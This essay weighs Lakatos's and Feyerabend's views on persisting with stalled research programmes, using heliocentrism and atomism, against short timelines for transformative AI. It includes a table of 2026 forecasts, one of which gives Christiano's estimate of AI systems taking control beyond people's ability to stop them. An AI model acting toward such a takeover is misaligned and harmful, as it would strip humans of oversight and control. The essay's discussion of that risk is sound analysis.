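# Slow recoveries in science and the short timelines of alignment research

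## The case for persistence and the problem of a deadline

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. They have no agreed method. They work on competing research agendas, each with its own assumptions and tools, and some of these agendas stall. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about how long it makes sense to stay with a stalled line of research. Those who favour staying can point to theories that many scientists had written off but that later proved right, such as the theory that matter consists of atoms. But those recoveries took decades or centuries, and AI may transform the world within years.

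Suppose a foundation has funded eight researchers for four years to work on one agenda. The first two years produced papers that other groups used, but the last two produced failed experiments, each with a plausible explanation written afterwards. The researchers now want five more years of funding. They argue that good ideas have often looked like this halfway through, and they may be right. The foundation still has to decide whether that justifies another grant when transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change civilisation) could arrive before the grant runs out.

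### Research programmes and how they fail

The usual vocabulary for this comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. In his 1971 essay on the history of science and its "rational reconstructions", he proposed judging research programmes instead of single theories in isolation. A research programme is a series of theories that share core assumptions and a plan for developing them. Scientists agree to protect the core, and the plan sets which problems they work on next and which anomalies they can leave for later. In Newtonian astronomy, the core was the laws of motion and gravitation. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept the laws and looked for an unseen body or an error in the observations.

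A programme progresses, on this account, as long as it keeps predicting new facts and some of the predictions prove true. It degenerates when its defenders only explain facts afterwards, whether those facts were discovered by chance or predicted by a rival programme. Lakatos wrote that followers of Descartes managed to account for everything the Newtonians predicted, but only after the Newtonians had predicted it, so the facts counted as support for the Newtonian programme alone. A programme that explains more than its rival by predicting new facts supersedes it, and scientists can then eliminate the rival, though Lakatos added that one might prefer the word "shelved".

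Lakatos's test fits alignment only loosely, because an alignment agenda is usually closer to an engineering plan than to a theory of nature. The nearest equivalent to predicting a new fact is probably correctly predicting that a method will work on a kind of system nobody has tried it on. By that measure the foundation's agenda looks degenerate, because it has had two years of failures, all explained after the fact. Lakatos used "stagnating" and "degenerating" for the same condition, but a funder has some reason to distinguish a group that has produced nothing because the problem is hard from one that has produced a new excuse every six months.

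### Why one may stay anyway

In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) argued that a failed test cannot settle whether a theory is false, because every test also relies on other theories. He imagined astronomers who test a theory of gravity against the orbits of bodies around a distant radio star and find that the measured positions contradict it. But the astronomers used a theory of radio-optics to get those positions, so the experiment shows only that the two theories conflict, and either could be false. His historical example, which he took from the philosopher Joseph Agassi, was Prout's hypothesis about atomic weights, which chemists refuted and later reinstated.

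Lakatos therefore concluded that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it "and even after". It is very hard to tell when a programme has degenerated beyond hope, and one that lags badly may still come back. But he required that the records of competing programmes stay public, and that a scientist who stays with a degenerating programme not deny its poor record.

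One of Lakatos's own examples shows how long the verdict can take. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed an unseen particle, the neutrino, to explain why energy seemed to vanish in a form of radioactive decay, and Enrico Fermi built a theory around it in 1933–34. The idea turned out to be correct, but Lakatos, writing in 1970, thought it very doubtful whether Fermi's programme had been progressing or degenerating at any time between 1936 and 1950.

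Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher who was both an ally and a critic of Lakatos, went further. Under his principle of tenacity, as he stated it in 1970, scientists should pick the theory that promises the most fruitful results and stick to it even when its difficulties are considerable. ("Tenacity" in general means continuing to work on an idea despite evidence against it or a lack of progress.) He argued that theories can improve and may come to resolve the difficulties they faced at first. Experiments also go wrong, and it can take a long time to find out why. Physicists needed about twenty-five years to explain the discrepant results that D. C. Miller got when he repeated the Michelson–Morley experiment on the speed of light. A new theory also often depends on neighbouring sciences that have not caught up with it. Copernicus's theory needed a good account of how telescopes and eyes work, and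 nobody should have expected one to appear immediately.

Feyerabend recommended tenacity only in combination with proliferation, in which other people develop rival theories at the same time. If scientists keep every theory whatever the facts, they need some other reason to abandon one, and a rival that turns the old theory's difficulties into successes provides it. A foundation that took this advice would fund both the stalled agenda and its competitors. This would be more expensive than tenacity alone, and Feyerabend set no limit on the spending.

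### The missing time limit

Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's rule of judging a programme "in the long run" has practical force only if someone says how long the run is. A programme that looks like it is degenerating may be at the start of a much longer advance, so without a time limit the rule forbids nothing. But any limit would be arbitrary, because the argument against rejecting a programme too early still applies when the limit is reached. If it was reasonable to wait ten years, why not eleven? Feyerabend concluded that Lakatos had kept his standards only as a verbal ornament.

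Lakatos replied that his critics had confused appraisal with advice. His standards appraise how a programme has done so far and do not tell anyone what to do next. "It is perfectly rational to play a risky game", he wrote, provided the player is not deceived about the risk. But he denied that this gives stubborn scientists much room, since for the most part they can persist only in private. He thought journal editors should refuse their papers, which would mostly restate the position or explain away the evidence, and research foundations should refuse them money.

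This reply seems right for individual scientists, who may gamble a career if they understand the odds. It is much less satisfying for the foundation, which only decides whether to pay and has little use for an appraisal that carries no advice. Lakatos did give foundations advice, but he did not say after how many bad years they should refuse, so Feyerabend's question came up again. In a footnote he conceded that such decisions take common sense, may be controversial, and must be open to appeal. There is therefore still a time limit, but the grant committee now sets it.

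Another drawback is that if every foundation had always followed the advice, comebacks would have depended on people who could carry on without foundation support. A nineteenth-century chemist with a private laboratory or a theorist with a university post could do that, but it is harder for researchers whose alignment agenda needs large computers and access to advanced AI models.

In ordinary science, nobody can answer the question "why not wait a little longer?", because a correct theory of atomic weights is worth having whenever it comes. An alignment method, however, is worth most if developers have it before they build the systems it is meant for. Transformative AI would therefore supply the time limit that Lakatos left out. Nobody knows when that limit will arrive, and it would apply to every agenda regardless of its merits.

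### The argument from the deadline

The case against leaning on history can now be put in three steps.

1. The failing research programmes that recovered took decades or centuries to do so.
2. An alignment agenda has only years in which to recover, because its results must be ready before transformative AI arrives.
3. Therefore past recoveries do not justify persisting with a stalled alignment agenda.

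The first step rests mainly on three cases: heliocentrism (from Copernicus's book of 1543 to the first measured stellar parallax in 1838), atomism (from Dalton's book of 1808 to Perrin's experiments about a century later) and Prout's hypothesis (from 1815 to the discovery of isotopes in the 1910s). These spans start when someone proposed the idea. A recovery lag in the strict sense runs from the idea's decline to its acceptance or practical use, so it is shorter and depends on which year one picks for the decline.

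The conclusion removes one reason for renewing the grant without giving a reason to refuse it. The foundation could still renew because the researchers are unusually good, or because nobody else is trying anything similar. The three recoveries were also never strong evidence that a given stalled programme will recover. They are famous because they succeeded, and there is no matching list of programmes that never recovered.

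However, the argument assumes that a future recovery would take about as long as the old ones did. This is doubtful if money or effort could have removed the causes of the old delays, or if AI speeds up research. The phrase "only years" in the second step also treats an uncertain date as a known one.

Lakatos's theory is no help with the causes. He held that to explain why research programmes develop at different speeds one may have to look at what he called external history, meaning everything about science that the logic of theories and evidence leaves out. Four causes of delay cover most of what matters here:

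- **A missing instrument.** The decisive observation needs equipment or material that nobody can yet make.
- **A missing result from another field.** The idea depends on a discovery that its own supporters are not in a position to make.
- **Too little work on the idea.** The next step is feasible, but few people are trying to take it.
- **Slow acceptance by the profession.** The evidence is good enough, and most scientists have not yet come round.

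Several causes of delay can operate at once, as they did with the neutrino. One was slow acceptance. When Pauli presented the idea at the Solvay conference of 1933, nearly everyone except two young physicists was sceptical, and in 1936 Paul Dirac was still making fun of the particle in print. Another was a lack of good material for testing Fermi's theory, which more enthusiasm in 1934 would not have supplied. Until physicists could make artificial radioactive nuclei in quantity, the only really suitable source was radium E, which turned out to behave in a very unusual way and seemed to contradict the theory.

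Funding can address some causes of slow recovery better than others. It helps most directly when too little work is being done, although some research is serial, with each step depending on the last, so doubling the staff does not halve the time. Slow acceptance may matter less in alignment than it did in chemistry, because a method could be effective once a handful of AI companies adopted it, even if the rest of the field disagreed. A missing instrument could be the worst case. If an agenda can be tested only on AI systems more capable than today's, those systems are the missing instrument, and they arrive at about the same time as the deadline.

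### How much time is left

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. People often quote a single year, usually the median, which hides most of what the forecaster believes. The philosopher Toby Ord made this complaint in March 2026. He argued that the lasting disagreement among experts should leave everyone with a broad distribution, and he published his own. It gives about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years and a one in ten chance that it is more than a century away.

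Ord used Daniel Kokotajlo as an example. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is known for short timelines because of the group's 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. His distribution was broad too. It peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that the event would happen by then.

Other forecasts from 2026 addressed other questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports the answers of a panel of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 65% chance that "Minimal AGI", roughly an AI that can do the kinds of thinking one would expect of an ordinary person, will arrive before 2028 (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, Digg, November 2026). Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, spoke about the risk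 of an AI takeover at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of science and technology | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
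| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century | Median expert 2050; median superforecaster 2047 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI systems call the shots on Earth and people cannot stop them | "High risk" within three years; some risk within 6 to 12 months |
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |

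The forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. Legg's bar is the lowest, so his early date is unsurprising. The Institute's panel had to consider every mainly non-physical occupation, so the hardest one determines the date. Its medians also assume that the event happens this century, and would be later without that assumption. Christiano described an outcome rather than a level of ability, and said that he had no quantitative model and that any number would be a subjective opinion. He guessed roughly even odds if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, and hoped the real figure would be much lower.

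Different definitions do not explain the whole difference, however. A takeover within three years requires AI capable of it, so such AI must be at least as likely in that period as a takeover. In March, Ord put roughly 10% on transformative AI within three years, under a definition that also requires a doubled pace of progress. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Christiano's "high risk" unless the extra requirement lowers it a lot, or something changed between March and November.

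On 5 November, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. The headline figure, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), was that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Outsiders cannot check much of the report's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

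Forecasters reacted within days. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. According to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now has an intelligence explosion in 2027. That report is second-hand and concerns another event, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, warned against conflating the automation of AI research with an intelligence explosion. He updated strongly towards the first happening soon, but only moderately towards it leading to the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the loop. Mowshowitz thought people had updated too much, and told readers to also prepare for life still being mostly normal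 in 2029.

There is some reason to share that caution, because the same forecasters had revised their timelines substantially in both directions within a year. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported the new horizon for superintelligence as 2034. Three months after that model came out, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. (The group defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.) A foundation that tied its grants to the latest central estimate would have had reason to revise its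 plans twice before the November report appeared.

Short timelines do not seem to lead everyone away from theory, either. Christiano spends most of his working time running the Alignment Research Center, whose researchers are looking for a theory-based approach to fall back on if current alignment methods fail completely.

The strength of the argument's second step depends on whose distribution the foundation uses. On Ord's distribution, a recovery that needs ten more years, which would be very quick by the standard of atomism, has a slightly better than even chance of finishing before transformative AI. On Kokotajlo's distribution from the same month, the chance is about one in four, since he put 76% on his milestone arriving by January 2037. If the explosion comes in 2027, there is no chance. A foundation that agrees with Ord can therefore accept that a recovery like that of heliocentrism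 would come far too late, but it still has to ask whether ten years would be enough for its own stalled agenda.

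## Heliocentrism: from Copernicus to measured parallax

In the third century BC the Greek astronomer Aristarchus of Samos proposed that the Earth moves around the Sun. As far as the surviving texts show, few people agreed, and for about eighteen centuries nearly all astronomers worked with a stationary Earth. Nicolaus Copernicus revived the idea in *De revolutionibus* (1543) and needed no new instrument or discovery to do so. Lakatos and Elie Zahar, in a chapter of Lakatos's *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978), wrote that someone with Copernicus's genius could have taken the step at any time between Aristotle and Ptolemy, or in the Arab world in the ninth century. If they are right, the longest delay in heliocentrism's history came from too little work on the idea.

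Historians disagree about that gap. The philosopher Crupi (2023), in *The case of early Copernicanism*, favours Lucio Russo's account, in which later Greek astronomers developed heliocentrism and their work disappeared when science in the region stopped for a long time. Crupi admits this is far from the mainstream view. Christián Carman thinks the ancient theory was so different that "the first Copernican was Copernicus", in which case there was no earlier programme to recover and the time should be counted from 1543.

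### Two objections to a moving Earth

Copernicus had no physics for a moving Earth. In Aristotle's physics, heavy things fall towards the centre of the universe, and the Earth rests there because it is heavy. Nobody could explain why a stone dropped from a tower would land at the foot of the tower if the ground were moving sideways.

The other objection was that astronomers saw no parallax in the stars, the apparent shift of an object when the observer changes position. A thumb at arm's length, for example, jumps against the background when one eye closes and the other opens. If the Earth circles the Sun, astronomers look at the stars from opposite sides of the orbit every six months, so a nearby star should appear to swing back and forth once a year. Copernicus replied that the stars are too far away for anyone to see this movement.

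He was right, and we can calculate by how much. A star's parallax is half its yearly swing, which is also the angle that the distance from the Earth to the Sun would span as seen from the star. If the parallax is *p* arcseconds (3,600 to a degree, 60 to an arcminute), the star is 206,265 ÷ *p* times as far away as the Sun.

- **Tycho Brahe, before 1590.** The best observer of the age measured positions to about one arcminute, according to Høg (2017), in *Astrometric accuracy during the past 2000 years*. With *p* = 60, he could have noticed the swing of a star up to about 3,400 Earth–Sun distances away.
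- **Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel, 1838.** He found a parallax of 0.314 arcseconds for the star 61 Cygni, which puts it about 657,000 Earth–Sun distances away.

The shift was therefore about 200 times smaller than the smallest angle Tycho could reliably measure. Even Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, has a parallax of 0.75 arcseconds, about 80 times smaller than that limit.

Tycho also objected that Copernicus's reply required enormous stars. Stars look like small discs to the naked eye. If a star appears one arcminute wide and its parallax is less than one arcminute, its diameter must be greater than the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Every star would be far larger than the Sun, which Tycho thought absurd. *Of Mites and Men* (2018) recounts that Johannes Kepler accepted giant stars in 1606. The discs were an illusion, but nobody at the time could show that. In 1651 the astronomer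 Giovanni Battista Riccioli weighed 126 arguments for and against Copernicus and, according to *The Starry Universe of Johannes Kepler* (2019), counted star sizes among the few decisive ones.

Tycho also published an alternative in 1588. In his system the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth, so it has the same relative motions as Copernicus's but predicts no parallax. Anyone who rejected Copernicus after that had a respectable theory to accept instead.

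### What each step was waiting for

Kepler showed in 1609 that Mars moves in an ellipse around the Sun. He gave up a circular orbit because it missed Tycho's observations by eight arcminutes. He could not have seen that discrepancy in data as rough as Ptolemy's star catalogue, where errors of about 25 arcminutes were typical. In 1627 he published planetary tables based on ellipses. They were far more accurate than those of Ptolemy or Copernicus, which could both misplace Mars by nearly five degrees.

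A missing instrument caused this delay, but it was of a kind that money could buy. Tycho had no telescope, but he had generous support from the king of Denmark. A team at Kassel in Germany reached the same precision at about the same time. Høg attributes such sudden improvements to heavy investment of resources and effort. A patron with the same interest in 1543 could probably have had such data decades sooner.

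Galileo's step also needed an instrument, the telescope, and astronomers could do little toward it until Dutch spectacle makers produced one around 1608. In 1610 Galileo saw that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the Moon. This ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement, in which Venus never passes behind the Sun, but not Tycho's.

Isaac Newton's *Principia* (1687) answered the physical objection. His laws of motion explain why people do not feel the Earth move, and his law of gravitation explains why the planets follow Kepler's ellipses so closely. Heliocentrism had been delayed by the lack of a result from another field, mechanics. Timberlake (2012), in *Seeing Earth's Orbit in the Stars*, writes that after the *Principia* there was little doubt that the Earth orbits the Sun.

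The first direct observation of the Earth's motion came by accident. In 1725 Samuel Molyneux and James Bradley set up a telescope to look for the parallax of the star Gamma Draconis. The star moved by 39 arcseconds between March and September, but its yearly cycle was three months out of step with the one parallax would produce. Bradley eventually worked out that the Earth carries the telescope sideways while light travels down it, so the observer has to tilt the telescope slightly. The tangent of the tilt is the Earth's speed divided by the speed of light, so a tilt of 20.2 arcseconds means that light travels about 10,210 times as fast as the Earth.

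Identifying this effect, the aberration of starlight, required a better instrument and Ole Rømer's 1676 estimate of the speed of light. The estimate was already half a century old, so the instrument seems to have been the constraint. In *A Letter from the Reverend Mr. James Bradley Savilian Professor of Astronomy*, Bradley credited its precision mostly to the instrument maker George Graham. Bradley thought the errors of earlier observers' instruments were often larger than the parallax they were looking for.

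Bessel made his measurement last, using a heliometer, a telescope whose main lens is cut in two so that the observer can slide the halves until the images of two stars coincide. Over a year he measured 61 Cygni against each of two fainter stars about 100 times. Reid and Menten (2020), in *The First Stellar Parallaxes Revisited*, reanalysed his data and got almost exactly the same parallax. The modern value for the star's parallax is 0.286 arcseconds.

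### How long the recovery took

The recovery lag depends heavily on which of these steps counts as the end. All the figures below start from Copernicus's book.

| End date | Event | Lag in years | Main cause of delay before the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1609 | Kepler's ellipse for Mars | 66 | Missing instrument (precise observations) |
| 1610 | Galileo sees the phases of Venus | 67 | Missing instrument (telescope) |
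| 1687 | Newton's *Principia* | 144 | Missing result from another field (mechanics) |
| 1729 | Bradley's account of aberration | 186 | Missing instrument |
| 1838 | Bessel's parallax | 295 | Missing instrument, then too little work |

Measuring the lag by practical use gives different results again. Erasmus Reinhold published planetary tables computed from Copernicus's models in 1551, only eight years after the book. But they were not reliably better than the old ones, and an astronomer could use them without believing that the Earth moves. Clearly better tables appeared in 1627, which makes the lag 84 years by that standard.

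The longest figure, 295 years, is the least defensible because it measures the time until one particular test, and astronomers had accepted Copernicus's theory long before then. Lakatos and Zahar called it absurd to say that the theory overtook its rivals only in 1838, because that would make almost every astronomer of the previous century irrational. They added that Bessel's discovery had very little effect. The Catholic Church had taken Copernicus's book off its list of forbidden works a few years earlier, on the grounds that the theory had already been proved. The year 1687 seems a better end date for acceptance by the profession, though it is also approximate.

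### Whether it was a recovery at all

Lakatos and Zahar also argued that the Copernican programme was progressive from the start. By Lakatos's original standard, which requires new predictions that prove true, it became progressive only when the phases of Venus were observed, which Lakatos dated to 1616. Zahar proposed that an already known fact can count as new support if it follows from the theory and the theory was not adjusted to fit it.

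The main example is retrograde motion, the backward loop that each planet periodically makes against the stars. Ptolemy had to build the loops into his model planet by planet. In Copernicus's model they follow from the basic layout, because an outer planet seems to go backwards whenever the Earth overtakes it. The layout also links the time between loops to the length of the planet's year. If an outer planet loops every *t* years and takes *T* years to circle the Sun, then 1/*T* = 1 − 1/*t*. Mars loops about every 2.14 years, so its year must be about 1.88 of ours. By Zahar's standard, Copernicus's programme had good evidence behind it in 1543.

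Many historians and philosophers think instead that the early Copernicans were lucky, since both systems could fit everything known in 1600. Neil Thomason objected in 1992 that Copernicus had surely set out to explain the planets' loops, so explaining them did not give his theory unexpected support, and that Lakatos and Zahar had ignored Tycho. Crupi answers the first objection with a test that doesn't depend on what Copernicus intended. The test is whether the core of a theory allows one known fact to be derived from another, independent one. He lists nine facts that pass this test under Copernicus's theory and fail it under Ptolemy's.

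Crupi's answer about Tycho is weaker, because it treats Tycho's system as a minor variant of Ptolemy's with the same core. *Galileo, Ignoramus* (2021) points out that Tycho and Copernicus describe the same planetary motions from different reference points. If "the planets circle the Sun" belongs to the core of Tycho's theory, the nine facts seem to follow from it too. So they are good evidence against Ptolemy but do little to decide between Copernicus and Tycho.

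The explanation for the delay depends on how good the evidence was. If it was good enough in 1543 to justify accepting heliocentrism, then astronomers were simply slow to accept it for much of the 66 years before Kepler. If it could not yet distinguish Copernicus's system from Tycho's, astronomers who held back after 1588 were reasonably waiting for better instruments and better physics.

It also affects what the case can show about tenacity. If the programme was progressing all along, it had no decline to recover from, so its success is no argument for staying with a degenerating one. Lakatos and Zahar do describe a later decline. Copernicus's simple model explained a lot, but to match Ptolemy in detail he had to add many small corrections that predicted nothing. On their account, Kepler and Galileo did not rescue that programme. They kept the moving Earth but abandoned the plan of building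 every orbit from uniform circular motions, which someone loyal to the whole programme would have continued.

### What more astronomers could have changed

Extra people and money could have helped most in the sixteenth century. Few scholars took up the theory before Kepler and Galileo, and anyone who could pay for large instruments and a staff could make precise observations. It is less clear whether more effort would have led to Newton's mechanics sooner, because the work partly had to happen in sequence. Newton's theory of gravitation drew on Kepler's laws, which had needed Tycho's data.

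More astronomers would have made much less difference to the search for parallax. Several looked for it in the seventeenth century. Robert Hooke announced a parallax in 1674 based on four observations, and John Flamsteed thought he had found one for the Pole Star, but both were wrong. More observers with the same telescopes would probably have reported more false parallaxes.

Precision depended on clockmaking, metalwork and optics, which improved slowly. Høg estimates that star positions became about 5.5 times more accurate per century over the 400 years after Tycho. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement takes about three centuries. Bessel needed a smaller improvement because he measured one star against others close to it in the sky, which is about ten times more accurate than measuring positions across the whole sky. Galileo had described this method in 1632, so astronomers did not lack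 the idea.

A shortage of work mattered only at the very end. Bessel had tried to measure the parallax of 61 Cygni as early as 1812 but had to wait for a better telescope. That telescope, a heliometer, reached him in 1829, but he did not begin the successful series of observations until 1837, after Wilhelm Struve had published a tentative parallax for the star Vega. *The first successful attempts to determine stellar parallaxes* (Dick and Ruben, 1988) summarises letters showing that Struve's attempt spurred Bessel on, and about a year later he had his result. Thomas Henderson had observed Alpha Centauri from South Africa in 1832–33 but did not work out its parallax until years after he returned to Britain. More staff at Königsberg or the Cape might have shortened the 295-year wait for the first parallax by up to eight years.

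## Atomism: from Dalton to Perrin

Greek philosophers proposed atoms in the fifth century BC, well before Aristarchus argued that the Earth moves. Their atomism predicted nothing that anyone could measure, so it is a weak basis for claiming a recovery lag of more than two thousand years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century* describes it as a philosophical thesis about the ultimate nature of matter. Robert Boyle's atoms, in the seventeenth century, had only shape, size, motion and impenetrability, and he could not connect them with any particular experimental result either.

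John Dalton, a teacher in Manchester, assigned weights to atoms in a book published in 1808, so that year is a better place to start counting. In his theory, all atoms of an element weigh the same, and compounds form when whole atoms join together. Therefore, if two elements form more than one compound, the weights of the first element that combine with a fixed weight of the second must be in simple ratios. For example, 12 grams of carbon combine with 16 grams of oxygen in carbon monoxide and 32 grams in carbon dioxide, a ratio of 1 to 2. Chemists soon confirmed the rule in a range of experiments, so the programme began well by Lakatos's standard.

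### Atomic weights without atoms

Dalton could not tell how many atoms of each element a compound contained. Water has about eight grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. If its formula is HO, an oxygen atom weighs eight times as much as a hydrogen atom; if it is H₂O, sixteen times as much. Dalton assumed the simplest formula. Other chemists made other assumptions, and for about fifty years they used rival tables of atomic weights.

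Chemists could also use the tables, and do the same work, without believing in atoms. "Atomic weight" could mean the weight of an element that combines with a standard weight of hydrogen. The Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius argued in 1815 that Dalton's atoms had no testable consequences beyond the laws about combining weights and volumes, which chemists already had. The French physicist Jean Perrin later explained why chemistry alone could not settle whether atoms existed. Chemists knew only the ratios between the weights. Perrin (1926) wrote in *Discontinuous Structure of Matter* that all the formulas would therefore stay the same if every atom became a thousand times smaller, or infinitely small.

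In 1858 the Italian chemist Stanislao Cannizzaro published a way to get those ratios without guessing. He started from Amedeo Avogadro's 1811 hypothesis that equal volumes of gas, at the same temperature and pressure, contain equal numbers of molecules. The density of a gas then gives the relative weight of its molecules. Cannizzaro compared many compounds of an element and took the smallest weight of that element in any molecule as the weight of one atom. If a hydrogen atom is given a weight of 1, a molecule of carbon monoxide or methane contains 12 units of carbon and a molecule of ethylene contains 24, so a carbon atom weighs 12.

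About 140 chemists met at Karlsruhe in September 1860 to agree on formulas and atomic weights. They made no binding decision, but a friend of Cannizzaro's handed out copies of his pamphlet, and most chemists came to accept Cannizzaro's weights over the following years.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many chemists used Avogadro's hypothesis in the 47 years before 1858 but could not make it work, partly because some vapours had densities that didn't fit. By 1860, organic chemists had also arrived at nearly unique formulas by a separate route, studying which parts of a compound they could replace with something else. The hypothesis was therefore not a dormant idea that one man revived, as the 47-year gap might suggest. Berzelius's argument also still held, because Cannizzaro's weights were ratios too.

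### The kinetic theory and its critics

The kinetic theory of gases, which James Clerk Maxwell developed from 1859 and Ludwig Boltzmann from about a decade later, gave atomism its first strong support outside chemistry. It treats a gas as a huge number of molecules moving at random. Their impacts on the walls produce pressure, and temperature measures their average energy of motion. The theory explained Avogadro's hypothesis and made the surprising but correct prediction that a gas's viscosity does not depend on its density. Berzelius had accepted Dalton's results without his atoms, but doubters could not accept the results of kinetic theory without molecules.

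The theory also made a prediction that failed. It requires a molecule's energy to spread equally over all the independent ways it can move. If there are *f* of these, heating a gas at constant pressure should take 1 + 2/*f* times as much energy as heating it at constant volume. For air the measured ratio is about 1.40, which gives *f* = 5, made up of three directions of travel and two of rotation. But the light that gases emit showed that molecules also vibrate. One vibration raises *f* to 7 and lowers the predicted ratio to 1.29. Maxwell saw that the theory could not avoid this conflict. The explanation required quantum theory, so more work on gases in the 1870s would not have found it.

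Meanwhile thermodynamics, the study of heat, energy and entropy, was doing very well without any assumptions about what matter consists of. From the late 1870s it could predict which way a chemical reaction would go, which atomists had never done. In the 1890s the Viennese physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach held that science should describe the connections between observations as economically as possible, and he accepted atoms only as an aid to thought. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading physical chemist in Leipzig, told a meeting of German scientists at Lübeck in 1895 that physics should be about energy instead of atoms. Boltzmann, who was in the audience, argued against him.

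Historians disagree about whether the critics had good scientific reasons. Peter Clark stresses that the kinetic theory made successful predictions for two decades or more but produced little for the rest of the century. If he is right, the theory was at least stagnating, and Ostwald's preference for thermodynamics was reasonable given the record. John Nyhof disputes this and puts more weight on the critics' philosophical objection to anything unobservable.

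### How to count molecules

To answer Berzelius, atomists needed to know the absolute weight of a molecule, which is equivalent to knowing Avogadro's number, *N*, the number of molecules in 32 grams of oxygen. The kinetic theory gave estimates between 40 × 10²² and 120 × 10²², but only by making doubtful simplifications, such as treating molecules as spheres.

The evidence that settled the question had been visible for decades. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny granules from pollen jittering constantly in water, and Jan Ingen-Housz had seen charcoal dust do the same in alcohol by 1784. Brown used a single lens, according to Duplantier (2007) in *Brownian Motion, "Diverse and Undulating"*. But nobody knew what to measure, because a grain changes direction so often that its speed along the path has no usable value.

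Albert Einstein solved this in 1905 by considering only how far a grain ends up from where it started, and ignoring the path it took. His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Molecules hit the grain from all sides, and the hits never quite balance. If the kinetic theory is right, a grain behaves like a very large dissolved molecule, and dissolved molecules exert the same pressure as a gas would.
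2. This pressure makes grains spread from crowded regions to empty ones, while friction with the liquid holds them back. For a sphere of radius *a* in a liquid of viscosity *η*, the rate of spreading is *D* = (*RT*/*N*) ÷ (6π*ηa*), where *T* is the absolute temperature and *R* is the constant in the gas law.
3. Spreading is the total effect of many random displacements. Along any one direction, the average squared displacement after time *t* is 2*Dt*.
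4. Therefore *N* = *RTt* ÷ (3π*ηa* × the average squared displacement).

An experimenter can find every quantity on the right-hand side with a microscope, a clock, a thermometer and the liquid's measured viscosity. In water at room temperature, a grain one micrometre wide should typically move about 7 micrometres along a given direction in a minute. If matter were continuous, *N* would be infinite and the grain would not move.

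Perrin began in 1908 with a different experiment. Air gets thinner with height because its molecules have weight but keep moving, and he reasoned that grains suspended in water should thin out in the same way. He needed grains of equal size, and worked daily for several months to separate a few tenths of a gram of them from a kilogram of gamboge, a yellow resin. Then he counted them at different depths under the microscope. The density of oxygen halves every 5 kilometres, and the concentration of grains in his best emulsion halved every 6 micrometres. So a grain's weight, minus its buoyancy, is roughly 800 million times that of an oxygen molecule. Perrin calculated the weight of his grains from their size and density, then divided to get the weight of the molecule, which gave *N* = 68 × 10²².

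Next he tested Einstein's formula. His careful measurements of displacement first gave 69 × 10²², then 64 × 10²² after his colleague René Costantin noticed that grains move more slowly near a wall. Einstein had also predicted how fast grains rotate, but hadn't expected anyone to check. Perrin made resin spheres 13 micrometres wide, large enough for him to follow small flaws inside them as they turned, and got 65 × 10²².

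Other physicists estimated *N* from phenomena unrelated to grains in water. The figures below come from Perrin's Nobel lecture, and a few date from after 1908.

| Method | *N* (× 10²²) |
|---|---|
| Kinetic theory of gases | 40 to 120 |
| Thinning of grains with height | 68 |
| Displacement of grains | 64 |
| Rotation of grains | 65 |
| Blueness of the sky | 65 |
| Radiation from hot bodies | 64 |
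| Charge of the electron | 61 |
| Radioactivity | 62 to 70 |

The modern value is 60.2 × 10²², so Perrin's first result was about 13% too high. This hardly mattered to the argument, because his formula could have given almost any value and the result was close to the existing estimates. The formula would have made *N* infinite if the grains had all sunk to the bottom, and zero if they had spread out evenly.

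Ostwald accepted atoms before most of these figures were available. In 1908 he wrote that scientists now had "experimental evidence of the discrete or grained nature of matter", as *Albert Einstein: His Annus Mirabilis 1905* quotes him. His stated reason was that Perrin's calculation used only the basic assumptions of the kinetic theory, without the usual simplifications. Einstein later recalled that the results had convinced Mach too, but *Viscosity from Newton to Modern Non-equilibrium Statistical Mechanics* lists Mach and the French physicist Pierre Duhem among those who continued to reject atoms. Most physicists and chemists accepted atoms without waiting for Mach or Duhem to agree. The specific-heat problem was still not fully solved, but it no longer stopped anyone from believing in molecules.

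### A century or fifteen years

As with heliocentrism, the lag depends on the end date. In this case the start date makes a much bigger difference.

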